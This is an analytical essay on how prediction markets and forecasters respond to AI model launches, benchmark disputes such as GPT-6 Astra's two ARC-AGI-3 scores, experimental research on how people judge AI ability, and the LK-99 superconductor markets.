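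GPT-5 was several models under one name, which made its scores confusing. Willison (2025) quoted Ethan Mollick, who noted that GPT-5 ranked first on one independent index at its "high" reasoning setting, but below the older GPT-4.1 at its "minimal" setting. A user who asked "GPT-5" a question could get either setting. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* lists the model as the best of 136 at its release on the organisation's index, which combines many benchmarks. It scored 150, against 145 for Google's model from June.

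Polymarket traders nevertheless moved sharply towards Google. The next day, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5*, discussed an article that had cited the market. One commenter read the market's graph as showing Google's chance rising from about 25% to about 80% when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI probably accounted for most of the corresponding fall in other companies' chances, though the commenter gave no separate figure for it.

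The article's author had taken the price as a sign that traders expected Google to announce Gemini 3 in August. Another commenter gave a simpler explanation, that Google's existing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was already ahead of GPT-5 on the table that would settle the market. The author doubted this and linked to the table. The commenter replied that it showed Gemini at 1,471 and GPT-5 at 1,462.

The table mattered because the market's rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, based the payout only on Arena ratings. The market would pay out on the company with the highest rating at noon Eastern time on 31 August. "Style control" would be off, so answers that were long or heavily formatted would keep their full advantage.

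Google's price jumped even though its model had not improved, which puzzled the commenter who had described the graph. The earlier price of 25% had allowed for the likelihood that GPT-5 would score higher than Gemini. Once GPT-5 had a lower rating, Google only needed to keep its lead for a little over three weeks.

No minute-by-minute price record is known, so it is impossible to check whether the price began to fall during the broadcast, when the ratings appeared or in between. Still, traders most likely reacted to the Arena score, because the rules made it decisive. If they had been judging GPT-5's abilities in general, OpenAI should have benefited, because the model led Epoch AI's index. The broadcast and its charts could have annoyed some traders into selling, but they don't explain why the price settled at a level consistent with the leaderboard.

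The rise from 25% to 80% multiplied the odds by 12, which could be reasonable even for a lead of nine points. A model with that lead wins only 51.3% of decided votes, but the market paid out on rank, so a small lead was enough if it was real. If each rating had a standard error of five points (an invented figure), the lead would be about 1.3 standard errors of the difference, and Gemini would have roughly a 90% chance of being truly ahead. Allowing for new releases and updates before the end of the month brings this close to 80%.

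Google won, and OpenAI's side of the market resolved NO, according to Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* If Google's price had gone straight from 25% to 80% and then to 100%, its squared changes would total 0.55² + 0.2², or about 0.34. The uncertainty at the start was 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The total is higher than the starting uncertainty because traders had favoured the losing side before the launch. One market isn't enough to prove a bias, but in hindsight the price before the launch looks worse than the reaction to the launch, as with Gemini in 2023.

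The longer-term forecasts barely moved. Between 18 July and 31 August, the median on Anthony's weakly general AI question shifted only 13 days earlier, and each end of the range containing the middle half of the probability changed by less than a month. The forecast could have swung briefly between those dates, but by the end of August it showed no lasting reaction to the launch, either to OpenAI's claims or to the disappointment that followed.

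### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players receive no instructions and must work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. Scores depend on both whether a player solves the games and how efficiently. To set a human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed a level. Humans can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones.

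On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same semi-private games. ARC Prize had run Astra in two *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, carries out its actions and manages its memory.

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model. The model writes notes for itself and decides which to keep, but loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter harness relies on memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses *compaction*, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version.

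OpenAI had argued for these features five weeks earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the official harness made its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, work out each game afresh at every move. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record of play once it passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI said it already used both settings in its own products.

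ARC Prize's results for Astra include six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9% is the best of six results, but choosing the best made little difference because the lowest was 96.7%. The harness made a far larger difference, since Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

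ARC Prize published both figures because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives a like-for-like comparison between companies. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it, and TNW notes that any developer can use the features involved. A customer might reasonably care more about the 99.9%, but the 62.7% is the better figure for a forecaster judging which company is ahead.

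Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored in a different harness, the Standard one, a gain of about 92 points. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had done this. With both models in the Standard harness, the gain is about 55 points. It is about 62 points when Astra's 99.9% is compared with the 38.3% that Sol scored with its memory features on, although OpenAI ran that Sol test itself, on the public games. The mismatched comparison exaggerated the improvement, which was still very large by either of the other comparisons.

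Another model also scored highly with a specially built harness. According to TNW, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness from the chip company Nvidia. This weakens Astra's 99.9% as evidence that OpenAI had a model far ahead of its rivals, and suggests more strongly that poor memory had been holding good models back.

### What OpenAI claimed and ARC Prize declined to claim

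OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9% (*GPT-6 Astra*, Japanese edition). Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called Astra "the best model we’ve ever tested". The foundation found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run in the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort.

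Even so, ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most problems outside a computer. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard after seeing the result.

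Other numbers in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication. A Fortune reporter compared archived copies of the post and found five altered figures, according to TNW's summary of the investigation. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A draft for journalists had given Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort.

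Two Stanford researchers used the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought last-minute changes were routine, because companies are still adjusting the model and the test software hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a score. That would help forecasters more than a ban on revisions, since some corrections make a figure more accurate.

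Astra's results were less impressive in tests by the company Artificial Analysis. It scored 61 on the version of the company's general index in use at the launch, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It made fewer errors than its predecessor on one test of knowledge but did worse on several others. Someone who read only the ARC-AGI-3 result could easily have expected equally large gains on other tests.

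### Forecasts before and after Astra

The forecast on the weakly general AI question moved a long way during these months, as did the one on Metaculus's harder question about general AI. These are the known medians for both in 2026:

| Copy of the forecasts | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
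| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | November 2030 |

The June figures and the later ones both come from Metaculus. The date of the newest copy is not entirely certain, but it is clearly later than the June copy, because comments on the weakly general AI question had risen from 617 to 682.

From autumn 2025 until July 2026, the forecast date moved later about as fast as time passed. On 30 October 2025, Anthony's question showed a median of October 2027, about two years away, and the median was still about two years away in June and July 2026. By October 2026, the expected wait had fallen to less than a year. The general AI date also moved about two years earlier between July and October.

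Astra is an obvious possible cause, but the copies are too far apart to confirm it. There is no known reading from the days around 3 September, and forecasters had other news to react to between July and October. For example, OpenAI announced a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, on the same day as the ARC-AGI-3 result. It is also impossible to tell whether forecasters had the 62.7% or the 99.9% in mind.

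The ARC-AGI-3 result is more relevant to the Metaculus question than a video of a film scene would be. One of the question's four tests requires a system to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and the ARC-AGI-3 games also reward exploring an unfamiliar world without instructions. But in ARC-AGI-3 the model receives each frame as text and has no time limit on each move, whereas the Atari game requires quick reactions to moving images. The Provider Adapter score may be the more relevant, because the question is about a complete system and does not obviously exclude software that manages its memory.

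Part of the apparent change may also come from how the crowd's probability was spread across dates. In the October copy, the crowd put a quarter of its probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed with the question still open. Some of that quarter probably comes from old forecasts that nobody had revised, as in December 2023, and some may come from people who think Astra or another system has already met the conditions and are only waiting for the ruling.

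If all of that quarter were out of date, removing it would move the median to the date by which the original forecast reached 62.5%. That date lies between September 2027 and November 2029, probably in 2028, which is much closer to the July median of August 2028. A fair comparison would require the same correction to the July forecast, but the share of its probability that lay on past dates is unknown.

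## Evidence from experiments and from the LK-99 superconductor markets

After an AI launch, forecasters react to a demonstration, benchmark scores and each other's opinions at once. In an experiment, researchers can show a person a single AI success or failure and record their estimates just before and just after. Most participants are members of the public earning a few dollars online, so the results suggest mistakes forecasters might make but don't show how often experienced forecasters make them.

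### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the *human generalization function*, their term for how people use what a language model got right or wrong to predict where else it will succeed or fail. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and reasoning puzzles.

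For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. As a result, people generalise from one question to another more often in their data than they would with randomly chosen pairs.

Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. On a random sample of 10,000 pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that a person would revise their estimate after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. In one example, seeing a model correctly answer a basic question about colour would probably not affect a person's estimate for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would.

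This difference may be reasonable, because anyone who expects mostly right answers should learn more from a wrong one. If a person thinks a model is equally likely to be a good one that answers 90% of questions correctly or a poor one that answers 50%, a right answer raises the probability that it is good from 50% to 64%, while a wrong answer lowers it to 17%.

Vafa and colleagues also estimated how well people's expectations would match the actual answers of eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For cautious users who require 99%, wrong answers count 99 times as heavily as right ones, and GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. They conclude that people can become overconfident in the largest models after a short interaction. The evidence for this is thin, because the best model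 in the cautious setting scored only 0.392, and the expectations were BERT's predictions of what people would think.

### From hard tasks to easy ones

People might also assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and the average person solved 67%. ChatGPT did about equally well at every level of difficulty and failed roughly one in five of even the easiest problems.

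The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's performance instead gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. They evidently assumed that a system capable of hard mathematics would rarely fail at easy mathematics. Their average estimate of 80% was almost exactly right, but they were wrong about where it would fail. They were also too certain, since 43% of their estimates were exactly 100%.

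In the next part of the experiment, about 800 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a very hard problem. They then saw it succeed or fail on another problem and revised their estimates. According to the researchers' regression, applied to the problems they used, a success raised the estimates about 13 percentage points more if the problem was hard for people than if it was easy, and a failure lowered them about 5 points more if the problem was easy than if it was hard. Participants were wrong to make either distinction in this case, because how hard a problem was for people did not predict ChatGPT's performance.

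A company could exploit this habit without hiding any failed attempts. ChatGPT solved most of the hardest problems, so a video could truthfully show it solving problems that nearly every adult gets wrong. Viewers would be impressed and would probably not guess that it failed a fifth of the easy ones. Publishing the number of attempts on the problems in the video would not correct this impression, because the choice of problems would be what misled viewers.

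That part of the experiment did not directly test whether success on hard tasks raises expectations on easy ones, because everyone in it revised an estimate for a hard problem. A separate experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux comes closer. 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Labels separated the problems into two types. Humans solved 78% of the easy type and 23% of the hard type, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

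When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants (about 20 of 59) chose it for both hard and easy problems. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", only 15% (9 of 58) did. Some people therefore assumed that the AI's advantage on hard problems extended to easy ones, even after many chances to notice the mistake, and a humanlike presentation made this more common. The groups were small, however. The mistake also made little difference to the expected score, since the final choice covered ten problems of each type and using the AI for all of them would produce 13.2 successes on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy.

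If the effect is real, it matters for launches such as those of Duplex and Gemini, in which Google gave its system a chatty or hesitant human voice. Viewers who hear a system that sounds like a person may expect it to have a person's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar tendency when people predicted a model's choices rather than its ability. Participants predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user, and their average predictions were closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

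### How people treat a striking failure

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. All the answers were useless, but some of the mistakes were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice on brands of baby food is a bizarre one.

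Participants' estimates of the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the bizarre mistakes than after the understandable ones. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the bizarre mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen the understandable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use it. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so a bizarre mistake did not indicate the general incompetence that it might in a human adviser.

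A later experiment did not find a clear effect of this kind. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 American adults watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then wrote their own instructions for further diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The bidding rules encouraged them to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

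Those who had seen mistakes on simple diagrams bid an average of $0.23, and those who had seen mistakes on complex ones bid $0.25. The adjusted difference was about one cent, with a standard error about as large, so it could easily be due to chance. But the result does not contradict Dreyfuss and Raux's, because a 5-point difference in the chance of winning 50 cents is worth 2.5 cents, which is within the margin of error. In a questionnaire, the simple-diagram group also lowered its opinion of AI's usefulness somewhat more.

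The difference between the experiments may also come from how much participants saw. Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics participants saw one result, while those in the diagram experiment saw ten, followed by a summary of the error rate. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of failures if it is easy to learn. A bizarre clip from a new product is closer to the single result, because the viewer usually doesn't know the product's error rate.

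The number of mistakes had a clearer effect. Average bids were $0.27 after one mistake in ten, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. This 6-cent fall is surprisingly small. Participants who took the observed success rates at face value and were indifferent to risk would have bid $0.45 after one mistake and $0.25 after five, a fall of 20 cents. Even someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely should have lowered the bid by about 17 cents.

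Participants may therefore have paid too little attention to the error rate, but they also had to write the instructions themselves. If they expected only half of their instructions to be good enough, the 17 cents would shrink to about 8, which roughly matches what they did.

### Whether vividness persuades

A launch video is usually more vivid than a table of scores. Psychologists call information vivid if it is concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to picture. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness on persuasion was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*), although many people assume that vivid information is more persuasive. *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1986) also found that vividness often made no difference to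 people's attitudes, and that it could make them either more or less favourable.

Blondé and Girandola's own meta-analysis is more positive. It pools 43 earlier experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. Vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and intentions to act by 0.39. When the researchers left out the most extreme results, these figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. An effect of 0.17 is small. A person who sees the vivid message will have a more favourable attitude than a person who sees the plain one about 55% of the time.

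Even these figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported no significant effect and gave no averages. They also noticed a lopsided pattern in the results, which can arise when researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing findings, although a formal test did not confirm this. Vividness had a larger effect on attitudes when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as a disease, so a product launch may be one of the settings where vividness helps most.

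These experiments are generally designed to vary the presentation without changing the argument, but a launch video may contain evidence that a table of scores lacks. For instance, the Sora clips showed that a model could keep a scene coherent for up to a minute. Forecasters who raise their estimates after such a video may be responding to its content. The experiments also measured attitudes and intentions, which may not change in the same way as probability estimates.

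People may also overestimate how much vividness affects others. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but the vivid messages did not change their own attitudes more. Someone who watches a spectacular launch video could likewise wrongly assume that it has persuaded everyone else.

### How striking the evidence is, and how much of it there is

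Research on how people weigh evidence offers a better explanation for overreaction to demonstrations. Griffin and Tversky's *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) distinguishes the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). According to *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001), Griffin and Tversky attribute both overconfidence and underconfidence to people paying too much attention to strength and too little to weight.

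Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 60% of the time. Three heads in three tosses looks like strong evidence that it favours heads, while 18 heads in 33 looks weak. Yet the probability that it favours heads is 77% in both cases, because each tail cancels out one head and heads lead by three both times. With 20 heads in 33, the probability rises to 94%, although heads make up only 61% of the tosses. Someone who judges by the proportion of heads will be too confident after the three tosses and not confident enough after the 33.

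A launch video is like the three heads, except that the presenter may also have left out failures. A benchmark score such as Devin's 79 successes in 570 problems is less striking but much more reliable. If forecasters think like the people Griffin and Tversky describe, they will change their forecasts too much after the video and too little after the score. Augenblick and colleagues' finding that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence supports this prediction. So do the small changes in the bids for the diagram tool, unless doubts about writing the instructions explain them.

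Forecasts of benchmark scores provide a rough test of the second half of this prediction, with mixed results. *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), a post by Scott Alexander, quotes AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's summary of the first two years of AI forecasting. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind significantly underestimated progress on MMLU, the set of exam questions that Google later used to promote Gemini. *Superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records, probably underestimated progress too. But Metaculus users were well calibrated and did slightly better than Steinhardt. People who give too little weight to past scores would be expected to underestimate progress, but general caution about new technology could have the same effect.

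### LK-99 and its markets

In late July 2023, a group in South Korea announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but every confirmed one needs extreme cold or enormous pressure. The demonstration was exciting because a room-temperature version could transform technologies such as power lines and magnets, and other people could test the claim within weeks.

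A video showed a small piece of LK-99 partly floating above a magnet. Superconductors can float because they push magnetic fields out, but graphite, which is not a superconductor, can also float above a strong magnet. The video was therefore weak evidence, even if genuine. Laboratories in several countries quickly tried to make and test the material, and by mid-August most specialists had concluded that it was not a superconductor.

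Traders could bet on whether other laboratories would confirm the claim. Alexander reported that prices reached the 40s on Manifold and the 40s to 50s on Polymarket and Kalshi, an American exchange that, like Polymarket, uses real money. By 28 August the markets had fallen to between 5% and 10%. The LK-99 claim could be checked much sooner than the outcome of the market on AI-made films that rose after the Sora launch, which won't resolve until 2028, but the result doesn't necessarily show whether the earlier prices were reasonable.

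### Alexander's case that the markets were wrong

Alexander thought the traders had been "dumb" and had followed media excitement instead of expert opinion. The best physicists he knew had been very sceptical throughout. He had bet against LK-99 himself, with 10,000 mana on Manifold and $100 on Kalshi, and argued that having predicted the outcome was the simplest proof that it was predictable.

His winning bet is weak evidence on its own. A bet against LK-99 would win 55% of the time if the correct probability was 45%, and 95% of the time if it was 5%, so his win is only about 1.7 times as likely if the market was badly wrong as if it was right.

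Alexander wrote that he had made only $30. If that was his profit on the Kalshi bet, he must have placed it when the market gave LK-99 a chance of roughly 25%, well below the peak. That would mean he thought even that was too high.

He also looked at who held the largest positions on Manifold. The biggest bettors against LK-99 included superforecasters, traders with some of the site's best records, two of its founders, and well-known writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz. He found nobody with comparable credentials among the biggest bettors in favour. This is better evidence than his own profit, because these people had earned their reputations before LK-99 appeared.

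However, the list of positions doesn't show when they bought. Some may have joined only after the first failed replications, when betting against LK-99 took less foresight. Good forecasters might also habitually bet against exciting claims, and so would have won here whatever they knew about physics. And on Metaculus, small groups of top forecasters have usually done worse than the whole crowd, so their disagreement with a market doesn't show who was right.

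Alexander first suspected that play money was the problem, because Manifold gives new users mana to bet with. He dropped this explanation when he saw similar prices on the two real-money sites. The similar prices suggest that real money was not enough to prevent the mistake. However, the three platforms are not independent evidence, because traders on each could see the others' prices and read the same news.

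He thought too few well-informed traders bet against those who wanted an exciting claim to be true. He would have bet more himself, but it took too long to transfer money to Kalshi. Sceptics can correct an overpriced market only if they bet enough money before the news changes.

### Whether the price was fair at the time

Alexander also considered whether the markets had combined the available evidence well and changed only when new evidence arrived. He rejected this explanation, but the price path alone is not enough to rule it out. A market that began at 20%, rose to 45%, fell to 7% and ended at zero would have squared changes totaling about 0.21. The average for a rational forecaster who began at 20% is 0.16, so this path would not be unusual.

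Claims that turn out to be false also reach high prices fairly often. If a market always gives the correct probability, a claim that starts at 20% has up to a 44% chance of reaching 45% at some point, and more than half of the claims that reach 45% will turn out to be false. Up to three in ten false claims that start at 20% could therefore reach 45% without any trader making a mistake.

The reply is less convincing when we consider what evidence could have justified 45%. To reach that figure, a trader who gave the claim a 5% chance before seeing any details would have to judge those details about 16 times as likely if LK-99 was a superconductor as if it was not. A video of partial floating could hardly be such strong evidence, since materials that are not superconductors can also float. Early reports from other laboratories might have been strong enough if they had been careful and independent.

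A starting probability of 20% would require a likelihood ratio of only about 3.3, but 20% is generous for a claim that would overturn decades of experience. Traders probably did overreact to LK-99, although this conclusion relies more on the claim's low initial probability and on what experts thought than on the later fall in the price.

### Why Metaculus is hard to compare

The probability on the most popular Metaculus question about LK-99 was lower than in the markets. Alexander thought this was probably because of the resolution criteria. As he understood them, Metaculus required the first replication attempt to succeed, whereas any successful replication would count elsewhere. Apart from that, he believed the Metaculus forecasts were similar to everyone else's.

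This difference in the rules can have a very large effect. Suppose ten laboratories try to replicate the result. If LK-99 is a superconductor, each has a 50% chance of confirming it, because the material is hard to make. If it is not, each has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a success. These figures are invented, and they treat the laboratories as independent:

| | First attempt must succeed | Any of ten attempts may succeed |
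|---|---|---|
| If LK-99 is a superconductor | 50% | 99.9% |
| If it is not | 5% | 40% |
| Forecast by someone who thinks it has a 20% chance of being one | 14% | 52% |

The same opinion about the material produces a forecast of 14% under one rule and 52% under the other. Much of a market price in the 40s or 50s could therefore reflect the chance that somebody would announce a false success. This chance would matter much less in a market that required a peer-reviewed replication. If each laboratory had a 1% chance of reporting a false success, the 52% forecast would fall to about 28%.

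When Alexander wrote, he did not yet have the Metaculus Prediction, the site's weighted forecast, for LK-99. It could have shown whether the site's better forecasters were more sceptical than the rest on the same question. Comparing platforms with different rules cannot show this.
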